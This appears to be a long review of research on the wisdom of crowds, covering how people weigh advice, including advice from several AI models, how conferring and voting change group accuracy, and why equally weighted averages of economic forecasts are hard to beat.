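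The students also gave weight to advisers' estimates that were close to their own and largely ignored distant ones, which Yaniv and Milyavsky call *egocentric trimming*. Bochner and Insko had found something similar in a 1966 experiment on persuasion. People read a message recommending how many hours to sleep a night, and the recommended amount varied from eight hours to zero. The further the recommendation fell below eight, the smaller the fraction of the distance to it that readers moved.

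Ignoring extreme estimates can help, but it matters whether they are far from one's own estimate or from the group's. Suppose a student dates an event to 1850, and four others say 1840, 1790, 1785 and 1780. If she drops the estimate furthest from her own, 1780, the mean of the rest is 1816. If she drops the estimate furthest from the group's mean of 1809, which is her own, the mean of the rest is 1799. Yaniv and Milyavsky found that dropping the estimates furthest from the group's consensus improved accuracy. The students they tested gained a lot from the advice, but less than they could have, because they dropped the estimates furthest from their own.

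Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested how people use others' estimates when they have no opinion of their own, and so can't discard the estimates furthest from it. In their first study, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. One group saw the name of each food, made an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. The other group saw only a letter instead of the food's name, along with six estimates from people who had known what the food was.

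| | Students who saw the food's name | Students who saw only a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of their own first estimate, in calories | 91.2 | none made |
| Average error of their final estimate | 76.2 | 66.0 |
| Average error of the plain mean of the six estimates | 55.2 | 54.9 |
| Final answer identical to the first estimate listed | 52.5% | 12.3% |
| Confidence in the final estimate | 56% | 47% |

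The students who didn't know what food they were judging were more accurate and less confident than those who did. The students who knew kept their own first estimate more than half the time. They had six estimates, including their own, but were no more accurate than an average of two estimates, which had an error of 74.1.

In a second study, the students who saw the food's name gave only a final answer, because writing down an initial estimate might commit them to it. The result hardly changed, with errors of 76.0 calories for this group and 66.1 for the letter group. Knowing the name alone made people weight the advice unevenly, presumably because they formed an estimate in their heads and favored the advisers who came close to it. In a third study, students in the letter group first gave an estimate from the advice alone, then learned the food's name and could change their answer. They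 were again more accurate than the other group.

How much advisers differ also affects how much people trust them. The Fuqua School of Business describes ongoing research by Soll, Larrick and Bruce Mei in which participants imagined owning a retail company and received predictions of its value from four consultants. Some had consultants from four different fields, and others had four from the same field. Participants who saw only the consultants' expertise said they would rely more on the diverse group. But those who saw only the predictions trusted consultants more when their answers were similar.

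Distrusting a panel that disagrees is partly reasonable, since disagreement among forecasters often means the question is hard. But when different panels answer the same question, close agreement within one may just mean that its members learned the same methods and will make the same mistakes.

People cause some of the agreement they get from advisers by revealing their own estimates. In a study by Jessica Reif, Larrick and Soll, participants estimated the height of the Chicago Tribune building and then chose a question to ask when seeking a second opinion. About 40 percent chose one that revealed their estimate. Three quarters of those who wanted to seem competent did so, compared with a quarter of those who wanted to avoid influencing the adviser. An adviser who hears an estimate of 650 feet is likely to give an answer closer to 650, so averaging the two estimates removes less error.

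When people can choose between an expert and a whole panel, most prefer the expert. In three experiments in *The wisdom of select crowds*, participants were drawn to experts and disliked crowd averages. But they liked and were willing to use a *select crowd*, a small group picked for past accuracy whose judgments are averaged with equal weights.

### Shared evidence, and words instead of numbers

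An average of probabilities is usually too cautious when the advisers have separate evidence, but not when they all have the same evidence. Strueder and Windschitl, in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested whether people notice this difference. Earlier research had suggested that they mostly don't.

Participants estimated a doubles team's chances in a company tennis match. Each team consisted of two employees paired at random, so their skills were unrelated. Two scouts gave forecasts. In some matches both scouts had watched both players, and in others each scout had watched a different player. Participants gave one estimate after the first scout's forecast and another after the second's. In the first study, with 241 participants, the two scouts always gave identical forecasts. In the second, their forecasts differed slightly.

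Participants correctly moved further from 50 percent when the scouts had separate evidence, but the experiment made the separation very plain. A newspaper reader who sees two economists' recession forecasts doesn't know whether both relied on the same employment report, and people rarely think about shared evidence unless someone points it out.

The form of the forecast mattered too. Some scouts gave percentages, and others used phrases such as "rather likely." Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022) had found that people tend to average two numbers but to count each phrase as a further reason for confidence, so two advisers who both say "likely" make an event seem more than likely. Strueder and Windschitl found the same pattern. They had also expected people who heard phrases to pay more attention to whether the scouts' evidence was separate, but the format made no difference to that. Verbal forecasts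 therefore push people toward certainty whether or not the second is based on new evidence. This makes their judgments more accurate when the scouts have watched different players, but too extreme when each scout has watched both.

### Advice from several AI systems

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied how people use advice from several AI systems on the same question, in an online experiment conducted in Japanese with 348 people. Each participant did one of three tasks, predicting from a short profile whether an American earned more than $50,000 in the 1990s, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again.

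The AI advisers were *decision trees*, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests. A language model, GPT-4o, wrote a short explanation of each prediction. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases, but which 35 differed between trees. Participants were right on 64 percent of the cases before they saw any advice. In the main study, 260 people received advice from one, three or five trees. For each case they gave an answer, read the predictions one after another, and answered again.

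On the income task, average final accuracy was 70.6 percent with one AI and 73.7 percent with three. On the dating task, median accuracy was 64 percent with one and 68 percent with three. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. With only about 30 people per group, these results don't prove that five are worse than three, but they rule out a large and steady gain from adding advisers.

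A participant who always copied the same tree would have scored exactly 70 percent. People with one adviser barely beat this on income, and on dating the typical participant scored below 70 percent even with three advisers. If the trees' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78 percent of the time and a majority of five 84 percent. Trees built from the same data share many mistakes, so the real majorities were probably less accurate.

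Participants paid close attention to how many of the AIs agreed. The table shows how often they switched to the AI majority's answer when it contradicted their first answer.

| | Three AIs, unanimous | Three AIs, split 2 to 1 | Five AIs, unanimous | Five AIs, split 4 to 1 | Five AIs, split 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
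| Dating | 63% | 35% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Following a unanimous panel usually helped because the panel was usually right, but people found it hard to resist when it was wrong. On the income task, participants whose first answer was right kept it only 21 percent of the time against three AIs that were all wrong, compared with 60 percent when one AI agreed with them. With three AIs, seeing a split panel improved accuracy on all three tasks but made people less confident. With five AIs, a four-to-one split also improved accuracy, but a three-to-two split did not significantly improve it on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this last result to hesitation and confusion.

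Tsuchiya and Baba interpret the switching as a blend of vote counting and social conformity, but the evidence for conformity is weak. Someone who felt no social pressure would also switch more often against a unanimous panel of three than against a two-to-one majority, because unanimity is stronger evidence. Participants reported little pressure, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and those who felt more pressure switched significantly more in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. Tsuchiya and Baba also argue that accuracy would have kept rising with panel size if people were only counting votes, but even a perfect vote counter's accuracy levels off if the AIs make the same mistakes.

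In a second study, another 88 people received advice from panels of three AIs with human names, photographs and a conversational style. These human-like features made no significant difference to people's accuracy or to how often they switched.

### Three explanations

If people avoid averaging because they misjudge the arithmetic, they should do better when they can see the bracketing, and in Larrick and Soll's experiments they did. The same mistake could also explain why people like select crowds, since someone who thinks an average is only as good as its typical member would prefer an average of the best few to an average of everyone. But the arithmetic is the same whoever made the estimates, so a misconception about it can't explain why Soll and Mannes's participants averaged readily when both estimates came from other people but stopped when one was their own.

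Overconfidence explains more of that difference. In the dot experiments, confidence predicted who would ignore the group but not who was good at the task. In the calorie experiments, the less accurate students were more confident. Tsuchiya and Baba's results include a more direct test. Their questions had only two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the AI majority disagreed, one of them was right. After weighing the advice, participants with a single AI chose the right answer in 54 percent of these cases on income, 49 percent on reoffending and 46 percent on dating, about the same as chance. They would have done better by always siding with the AI, which was more accurate overall.

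The third explanation is attachment to one's own view, and the calorie experiments give a rough idea of its size. Students who knew the food's name missed by 21 calories more than the plain average of the six estimates did. Students who saw only a letter missed by 11 calories more than the average did, so having no opinion of their own cut the extra error by about half. The remaining error can't come from attachment, since these students had no opinion to defend. They still didn't take the plain average, even though they had no way to tell which of the six anonymous advisers to believe.

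Hiding the food's name limits what the experiment can explain, because it removes both the students' own opinions and the knowledge they might use to tell good advice from bad. The two are hard to separate in any design. Someone who knows roughly how many calories an orange has will discount an adviser who says 320, and may be right to do so.

Some people may want the decision to be theirs. One participant in the reoffending task wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility." A judge or a doctor has good reasons to feel this way, and someone who does might accept a small loss of accuracy. This motive doesn't apply to the finance chief if she only wants the best forecast.

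### Is choosing a reasonable habit?

The best argument for choosing a single judge is that people outside the laboratory often know which judges are good. Soll and Mannes agree that choosing can perform well in certain predictable situations. According to the PAR model, these are situations where one judge is clearly better, the decision maker can tell which one, and the judges tend to err in the same direction.

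Many of the experiments gave people no chance to learn which advisers were reliable. Yaniv and his colleagues drew new advisers at random for every question and identified them only by number, so nobody could build up a reputation. A habit of looking for the expert may serve people well among colleagues they have known for years and still look foolish in such an experiment. The results show that people don't switch to averaging when they have no grounds for choosing, but they are much weaker evidence about how well people choose when they do have grounds.

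The defense is weaker at explaining which estimate people chose. Soll and Larrick's participants kept their own estimate 3.6 times as often as they adopted the adviser's. If they had been choosing by skill, they should have adopted the adviser's estimate about as often as they kept their own, unless the advisers were much less skilled.

Another defense of choosing is that people needn't know who is better in general if they can tell who is closer on the question at hand. For example, a tourist who has just seen the date on a monument shouldn't average it with a friend's guess. In the dot experiments, participants were more confident when they were right, but only by about four points out of 100.

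Choosing question by question requires far more than that. Suppose a decision maker and her adviser are equally accurate, with independent, unbiased and normally distributed errors, and her chance of spotting the closer estimate is the same on every question. Choosing then matches averaging on squared error only if she spots the closer estimate 89 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, she has to spot it 73 percent of the time. She should keep her own answer when she knows it is right, but on other questions she would have to be very good at telling which estimate is closer for choosing to do as well as averaging.

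## Experiments with independent crowds and with crowds that confer

An experiment with only a few questions can make a crowd look wise or foolish depending on which questions the researchers pick. To reduce this problem, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, asked 1,000 questions, 20 in each of 50 domains such as the populations of countries, the calories in foods, tree species and Academy Award winners. Over three weeks, 1,707 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, gave about 510,000 answers. Some participants answered alone, and others first saw information about other people's answers.

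### Crowds whose members answer alone

Simoiu and colleagues took the median as the crowd's answer to a numerical question and the most popular option as its answer to a multiple-choice question. They then ranked this answer by accuracy among the individual answers. On average, the crowd ranked at the 66th percentile on numerical questions and the 60th on multiple-choice ones.

The multiple-choice figure is low partly because of ties. If 90 percent of participants get a question right and the crowd does too, the crowd ties with all of them and ranks only at the 55th percentile. The crowd chose the right option on 72 percent of the multiple-choice questions. On the others it ranked in the bottom half, although the paper's introduction says it did at least modestly better than average on every question.

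The crowd did much better over a whole domain. Simoiu and colleagues gave each participant one score for all 20 questions in a domain and ranked the crowd among those scores. The crowd's average rank was the 86th percentile in numerical domains and the 87th in multiple-choice ones.

The crowd's rank rises when it is averaged over many questions, because people who beat the crowd on one question are often lucky. Suppose the crowd's average rank on the questions in a domain is 62, and everyone is equally skilled, so each person's rank on each question is pure chance. Over 20 questions the luck mostly evens out, and almost everyone's average rank falls between 37 and 63. The crowd's 62 is better than about 97 percent of them. If people differ in skill, the crowd's rank rises less. If the standard deviation of people's long-run average ranks is 20 points, more than a quarter of them would beat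 the crowd over any number of questions, and the crowd would be at about the 72nd percentile over 20 questions.

Two real domains show the same difference. The crowd's average rank on single questions was 62 in both. When participants estimated retail prices, hardly anyone did consistently well, and the crowd ranked 32 points higher over the whole domain than on single questions. When they estimated the populations of countries, some people were consistently better than others, and the crowd ranked only 13 points higher. A participant at the 80th percentile for population estimates did consistently better than the crowd, so anyone who could identify such a person beforehand would have done better to rely on that person than on the crowd.

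Simoiu and colleagues tried to exclude questions that everyone could answer and questions on which nobody could develop expertise. A crowd adds little on either kind, so these ranks probably overstate how well crowds do on questions in general.

### Seeing other people's answers

Of the participants who didn't answer alone, one group saw the three most recent answers to the question, another saw three of the most confident answers, and a third saw the current consensus. The consensus was the median answer so far for numerical questions and the three most popular options, in order, for multiple-choice questions. The first three people to answer a question saw nothing. The table gives the crowd's average percentile among people who answered alone.

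| What participants saw | One numerical question | One multiple-choice question | A numerical domain | A multiple-choice domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 60 | 86 | 87 |
| Recent answers | 69 | 60 | 88 | 85 |
| Confident answers | 67 | 59 | 81 | 83 |
| Current consensus | 63 | 57 | 81 | 80 |

Showing the consensus lowered all four ranks, and three of the four drops were statistically significant. The crowd also got fewer multiple-choice questions right, 67 percent instead of 72. Showing recent or confident answers made no significant difference.

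The harm from seeing the consensus is less clear for numerical questions. The crowd's answer missed the true value by 19 percent on average when participants saw the consensus and by 22 percent when they answered alone. Seeing the consensus may have prevented some very large misses while making the crowd slightly less accurate on most questions.

Simoiu and colleagues traced the lower ranks to early mistakes. The first three answers to a question are sometimes bad by chance. Later participants who saw a bad consensus stayed close to it, so the crowd never recovered, even though participants could see how many answers the consensus was based on. Crowds that saw recent or confident answers did recover from bad starts. An early mistake disappears from a list of the three latest answers once three more people have answered, unless one of them repeats it.

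Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, had earlier reported a different kind of harm. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, gave five estimates for each question, and earned money for accurate ones. Between estimates they saw the group's mean, all 12 individual estimates, or nothing.

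Students who saw others' estimates moved closer together, but the error of the group's combined estimate hardly changed. Lorenz and colleagues also measured how central the truth was among the 12 estimates, on a scale from 0, when all the estimates lie on one side of the truth, to 6, when half lie on each side. Seeing others' estimates lowered this score by about one. The students also became more confident, so a decision maker consulting such a group would find more agreement and confidence but no more accurate an average.

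This is weaker evidence against conferring than the paper's title suggests. By the diversity prediction theorem, the students' own squared errors must have fallen on average, and *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) cites a reanalysis by Farrell that confirmed this. Letting the students see each other's estimates would not have hurt someone who wanted only the group's average, but it would have misled someone who used the range of estimates to judge how far to trust that average.

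The group's error even fell slightly, partly because of how the estimates were distributed. Most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high. For the murder question, the correct answer was 198, the median first estimate was 170, and the mean was 838. Students who saw the group's mean therefore raised their estimates toward the truth. In experiments on estimating large quantities, *Crowd control* (2021) found that people gave more weight to others' estimates when these were higher than their own, which partly corrected the usual tendency to guess too low.

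Conferring makes a shared bias harder to notice when nothing corrects it. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) point out in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* that when members of a biased crowd see each other's estimates, their own estimates cluster around the biased answer. The crowd then appears to agree on a value that may be far from the truth.

### Equal influence and dominant members

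When members of a crowd confer and move toward its average, the average changes only if some move a larger fraction of the way than others. Suppose the truth is 100 and three judges say 105, 140 and 160, an average of 135. If each moves halfway to the average, it stays at 135. If the most accurate judge moves only a tenth of the way and the others still move halfway, the estimates become 108, 137.5 and 147.5, and the average falls to 131.

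Becker tested this with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in an experiment published in 2017. The 1,360 participants estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the calories in a meal, and could revise each estimate twice. Some were in networks of 40 people, where either everyone had the same number of contacts or one randomly chosen member had far more contacts than anyone else. Before each revision, people in the networks saw the average of their contacts' estimates. A control group revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

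In the equal networks, the spread of the estimates fell by 43 percent and the average individual error by 23 percent. The error of the crowd's mean fell by 10 percent and that of its median by 12 percent. In the control group, individual errors fell by only 3 percent and the crowd's average did not improve. The crowds in equal networks improved because accurate people revised their estimates less than others did. This difference held even after Becker allowed for accurate people usually starting closer to their contacts' average, and so having less distance to move.

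Networks with a dominant member showed no reliable improvement. The error of the group's mean fell by 43 percent when the dominant member's first estimate was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and rose by 19 percent when it was on the other side. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, concludes that the key network property for the wisdom of crowds is centralization, the degree to which influence is concentrated in a few members.

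*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzes four experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker, with 2,885 participants. Concentrated influence tended to help when a few estimates were far too high, and equal influence was better when the estimates followed a bell curve.

Suppose the truth is 100 and five people say 60, 80, 90, 110 and 310, an average of 130. Four of the five are below that average, as is the truth. If one randomly chosen person gets a fifth of the weight and the plain average gets the rest, there is an 80 percent chance that the result is better than 130. But if the fifth person is chosen, the result is 166. The expected error over the five possible leaders is still 30, the same as for the plain average. By Jensen's inequality, a randomly chosen leader can make an improvement more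 likely but can never lower the expected absolute error. Almaatouq and colleagues found smaller errors in the real groups as well, so the influential members were probably better than randomly chosen ones. The median, which doesn't require anyone to confer, misses by only 10 in this example.

Free discussion often produces dominant members even when everyone has the same chance to speak. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, put 4,000 people into groups of 20. Half of the groups discussed a question in an online chat for three minutes, and the other half only exchanged numerical estimates. The group's mean became more accurate in 54 percent of the chats and 45 percent of the numerical exchanges, and neither rate differs significantly from chance. The numerical exchanges didn't repeat the improvement found in 2017, but they still made the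 mean more accurate when the inaccurate members revised more than the accurate ones.

Whether a chat improved the group's mean depended on the members' first estimates. The mean improved in 69 percent of the chats when most members started on the same side of it as the truth, and in 40 percent when most started on the other side. A group was also more likely to improve if its most talkative member started on the truth's side, though talkative people were no more accurate than others. This pattern explains why earlier experiments on discussion had disagreed, but it gives little help to a group that doesn't know which side of the mean the truth is on.

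### Why votes behave differently

Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) argue in *The Crowd Classification Problem* that when people vote, conferring tends to enlarge whichever majority the group starts with. This is because voters can only keep or switch their answers, while people making numerical estimates can move part of the way toward the group's average. They asked groups of 20 people factual questions, such as whether more or less than 60 percent of Americans think that science and technology improve our lives. Participants voted, saw how the others had voted, and could then change their votes.

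The share of correct votes rose by 9.3 percentage points on average in the 33 groups whose first majority was right, and fell by 6.3 points in the 26 groups whose first majority was wrong. In one group, the share voting for the wrong answer rose from 53 to 74 percent.

Accurate people were again less likely to change their minds. Thirteen percent of those who were right at first switched, compared with 21 percent of those who were wrong. This difference can improve a numerical average, but it is usually not enough to reverse a vote. If a group splits 12 to 8 for the wrong answer and only people in the minority switch, each switch adds a vote for the wrong answer, even if accurate people rarely switch.

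Exchanging numerical estimates before voting can enlarge a wrong majority even when the group's average estimate improves. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith reanalyzed a trial from the 2017 experiment in which people estimated the calories in a meal that had 729. If the question had been whether the meal had fewer than 600, 74 percent would have wrongly voted yes at first and 84 percent after seeing others' estimates. Yet the group's mean estimate rose from 435 to 466, closer to the truth. The majority grew because some people who started above 600 moved below it, toward the others. In general, the majority grows unless the threshold lies between the group's first median and the value on which the group is converging. If the threshold is picked at random from the members' own estimates, the majority grows about 79 percent of the time.

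They advise groups that have to vote to do so before anyone gives an opinion, and other groups to discuss the number and compare their average estimate with the threshold. In the calorie example, 466 is still on the wrong side of 600 but closer to it than before. The group should therefore have become less sure of its answer, but the vote made it look more sure.

Another of their suggestions is to share facts and leave out opinions. Even then, people's errors can become correlated if everyone relies on the same facts. Atwell and Twyman (2023), in *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, tested whether it helps to let people choose their own information. In one experiment, 947 people predicted the US inflation rate, and in another, 1,198 people estimated the number of candies in a bowl. Crowds whose members chose among several decision aids, such as pieces of information or rules of thumb, were more accurate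 than crowds whose members were assigned those aids at random. The improvement came from people's different choices, which led to different errors that partly canceled out, rather than from most people choosing the best aid.

### When the best argument wins

Discussion can overturn a wrong majority if someone can prove the right answer. Suppose a group is told that a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and is asked when it covered half the lake. Many people say day 24. Someone who sees that the answer is day 47 can convince the others by pointing out that the patch doubles on the last day.

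If each person has a 30 percent chance of solving such a puzzle, and anyone who solves it convinces the rest, a group of five gets it right 83 percent of the time. A majority vote among five independent people would be right only 16 percent of the time. Through discussion, the group can adopt its best member's answer without knowing beforehand who that member is.

This works only if the group hears the argument and accepts it. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports experiments with a version of the Delphi method, in which people typically answer, see others' answers and then revise their own, without meeting. Groups often went wrong on questions with a compelling wrong answer, even when people could have deduced the right one. Seeing that others chose an answer doesn't show why it is right. Participants who first said they were unsure learned more than those who were confidently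 wrong.

When nobody can prove the answer, a group often follows its majority. Simoiu and colleagues describe an experiment by Koriat in which deliberation made people more accurate on questions where individuals did better than chance, and less accurate on questions where they did worse than chance. Galesic's misleading questions, which most experts get wrong, are of the second kind. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith cite an analysis which suggests that even in juries, which discuss evidence at length, the initial majority is most likely to prevail.

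### Discussing and then averaging, or discussing and then choosing

Many estimates fall between these extremes. Few people can prove how tall the Eiffel Tower is, but a group can reason about how many floors would fit in it and reject absurd guesses. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at a live event eight questions of this kind. Participants first answered alone, then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Then everyone answered all eight again privately.

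The analysis covers the 280 groups with complete data. Averaging four group answers gave an error 49 percent smaller than averaging the 1,400 members' first answers. On the questions that the groups had not discussed, second answers improved the crowd's average by less than 3 percent, so having a second try doesn't explain the difference.

Nearly all the error left in the average of 1,400 people is shared bias. Navajas and colleagues found that groups' answers after discussion were less biased than the averages of their members' first answers, but varied more from group to group. The table uses invented figures to show how the average of four group answers can still be more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual answers. Individual answers have a bias of 10 and a spread of 30, and group answers have a bias of 3 and a spread of 16.

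| Estimate | Squared bias | Random error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 5 individuals | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| Average of 1,400 individuals | 100 | 0.6 | 100.6 |
| One group's answer | 9 | 256 | 265 |
| Average of 4 groups' answers | 9 | 64 | 73 |

The real results had the same pattern. One group's answer was not significantly better than the average of five independent first answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the average of ten people's. The large gain came from averaging the answers of separate groups. A decision maker who adopts the conclusion of one five-person committee after it confers is in effect choosing a single judge, and still has most of that judge's random error.

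People also answered privately a second time after the discussion. Averaging these second answers gave a 26 percent smaller error when each person came from a different group than when the answers came from whole groups. The average of five second answers from five different groups was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers. Overall, averaging second answers was more accurate than averaging the groups' agreed answers, although this varied by question.

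It is less clear what happened in the discussions. Navajas and colleagues tested seven simple rules that the groups might have used, including taking the median and giving more weight to confident members, and the groups' real answers were more accurate than those any of the rules would have produced. They then repeated the procedure with 100 people in a laboratory. According to WBGO (2018), a public radio station, these groups most often reported sharing arguments and reasoning together. WBGO also notes that the research consists of two studies, both about general knowledge. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, finds the result compelling but wants another team to replicate it, and points out that one minute is a short time for five people to discuss anything.

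## Records of economic forecasts

Professional economists forecast inflation and unemployment, which nobody can look up in advance, and companies and governments act on their forecasts, whereas nothing depended on how well people guessed the height of the Eiffel Tower. Surveys have collected thousands of these forecasts over more than half a century. Unlike participants in a controlled experiment, the economists are not assigned at random, and they join, skip quarters and leave as they please.

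The oldest quarterly record of economic forecasts in the United States is the Survey of Professional Forecasters. According to *The Wisdom of a Kalman Crowd* (2019), the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started it in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024) counts about 40 anonymous forecasters in a typical quarter and 604 different ones between 1980 and 2024. Because of this turnover, one forecaster's record may cover a calm decade and another's a recession, so their average errors aren't comparable. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) doesn't test weighted averages on the survey, because there is too little past data on each forecaster.

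### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The 1969 article by Bates and Granger that started this field used two statistical methods' forecasts of the airline passenger miles flown in each month of 1953. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the errors. The methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, while the average of their forecasts had 150. One forecast was too high and the other too low in only five of the 12 months, but those months account for 94 percent of the improvement from 192, the average of the two methods' mean squared errors, to 150.

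Bates and Granger also worked out which weights would give the smallest error. In theory the best weights can never do worse than equal weights, since equal weights are one of the options, but they may do hardly any better. In the air travel data, the best fixed weights, 52.5 and 47.5 percent, would have reduced the mean squared error by only 0.1, and finding them would have required all 12 results.

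In 1989 Robert Clemen reviewed two decades of work on combining forecasts and asked why the simple average was so robust. James Stock and Mark Watson later named this the *forecast combination puzzle*, after simple combinations repeatedly did better than sophisticated ones. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues found the same pattern when they reviewed more than 50 years of research in *Forecast combinations* (2022). In a 1982 competition with 1,001 data series, a simple average beat the individual methods. In the later M4 competition, a combination with equal weights came third on yearly data. Genre and colleagues tried many ways of weighting euro-area forecasters' predictions of growth and unemployment, and few beat the simple average.

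The usual explanation is that weights have to be estimated from past errors, and the estimates are themselves wrong. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) supports this explanation with simulations. To weight 50 economists by the full formula, the finance chief would need 50 error variances and 1,225 correlations. If she had ten years of quarterly forecasts from all of them, she could find weights that would have given a perfect combined forecast in all 40 quarters, but they would fit the chance errors of the past decade and would probably do badly in the next quarter.

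The cost of estimating weights is easy to calculate when the forecasters are unbiased and their errors are normally distributed and independent from one quarter to the next. If the weights come from the errors of $N$ forecasters over $T$ quarters, the expected squared error is higher than with the best weights by a factor of

$$\frac{T-1}{T-N}$$

| Forecasters | Extra squared error with 10 years of quarterly records | With 20 years |
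|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 11% | 5% |
| 10 | 30% | 13% |
| 20 | 95% | 32% |
| 30 | 290% | 58% |

Equal weights avoid this added error, so estimated weights are worth using only if the best weights would improve on equal weights by more than the table shows. Suppose five of ten forecasters make individual errors with a standard deviation of 10, the other five make individual errors with a standard deviation of 12, and a shared surprise with a standard deviation of 10 affects everyone. The simple average has a mean squared error of 112.2, the best weights have 111.8, and weights learned from ten years of records have 145. The shared surprise makes learned weights compare worse because it adds noise to the records and no weights can remove it.

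Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, prove that when the weights are estimated, a combined forecast can be biased even if every forecaster is unbiased, and its variance is larger than with fixed weights. A common remedy is to ignore correlations between forecasters' errors and weight each forecaster by the inverse of past squared error, which requires estimating only one number per forecaster. Smith and Wallis's simulations support this approach. The resulting weights are often close to equal. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) reports that weights based on recent errors were nearly uniform in almost every case, and differed noticeably only where one forecasting model was clearly better.

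*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers an explanation other than estimation error. It argues that the usual statistical tests can hardly tell two sets of weights apart, because both combinations use the same forecasts and uncertainty about those forecasts can easily hide the effect of the weights. On this view, many studies that found no gain from better weights could not have detected one. Both explanations could be true, since the gain could be hard to detect and also smaller than the error added by estimating the weights.

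Liu and Vasnev studied the six forecasters in the American survey who had predicted unemployment in at least 70 of the 80 quarters from 2000 to 2019, filling the gaps with each forecaster's earlier forecasts. From 2006 on, the simple average was more accurate than five of the six, and the sixth did only 0.4 percent better. The six forecasters' mean squared errors were, on average, 37 percent higher than that of the simple average. A weighted average, with weights estimated from the data available at the time, did 3 percent worse than the simple average. Six regular forecasters and one indicator are a small sample, but the finance chief would have gained almost nothing over the simple average even if she had known whom to follow.

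### Whether newer methods have solved the puzzle

Several recent methods beat equal weights, usually by limiting how far the weights can move. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, give less weight to forecasts far from this quarter's consensus, but also pull the weights toward values based on each forecaster's record. An economist with a good record therefore keeps some influence when she disagrees with everyone else. Their method did better than the simple mean and the other methods they tested on both the American survey and forecasts of Walmart's sales. *Time Series Embedding and Combination of Forecasts* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a combination rule by trial and error, and reports a better average ranking than the simple average on the same survey.

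In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network trained to combine two kinds of statistical forecast beat their simple average in only about 49 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the data. All these papers test methods their own authors designed, so they probably report larger gains than an outsider would find. The puzzle seems to hold in a weaker form. Careful weighting can do somewhat better than a simple average, but it takes skill and data, and the improvement is often small.

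*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* points out that equal weighting is good on average but has no limit on its worst-case loss. If one of three models fails completely, it still gets a third of the weight. Weighting by recent errors reduced the worst loss in that study from 9.7 to 2.8 percent. A company that depends on a single series, such as sales of its main product, may care more about the worst case than about the average over hundreds of series.

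### The same economists over a decade

Comparisons between forecasters are fairer when they cover the same quarters. Zarnowitz (1982), in *The Accuracy of Individual and Group Forecasts from Business Outlook Surveys*, studied 79 forecasters who each answered at least 12 of the 42 surveys between late 1968 and early 1979. He compared each person's errors with those of the group's mean forecast over the quarters that person took part in. He found no sign that people chose when to answer, and missed surveys seemed to come from absences, work pressure and neglect.

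Zarnowitz analyzed forecasts of six economic variables, each for the current quarter and the next four. He divided each person's root mean squared error by the group's, so a ratio of 1.1 means the individual's typical error was 10 percent larger.

| Variable | Forecasters who beat the group mean, averaged over the five quarters |
|---|---|
| Gross national product, in current dollars | 20% |
| Real gross national product | 22% |
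| Spending on durable goods | 24% |
| Price level | 26% |
| Unemployment | 29% |
| Business inventories | 33% |

In most of the 30 combinations of variable and quarter, the average ratio was about 1.1. The best forecasters had ratios between 0.7 and 0.9, and the worst had ratios between 1.4 and 2.2. Luck explains only some of the good records, since people who did well on one variable or quarter tended to do well on others, with an average rank correlation of 0.36 between variables. Zarnowitz reports that a few regular participants beat the group in most respects, though he knew of no forecaster who had been more accurate in all respects over a long period.

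The group's advantage was largest for the current quarter, with average ratios between 1.2 and 1.4 for five of the six variables. Zarnowitz suggests that forecasters have more independent information about the near future. This fits the mathematics of averaging, which cannot cancel errors that forecasters share, because errors in year-ahead forecasts come mostly from surprises that no economist foresaw. Reia and Fontanari found a similar decline in a longer run of the survey. The mean forecast of gross domestic product beat most of the economists in 73 percent of surveys for the current quarter and 66 percent for four quarters ahead.

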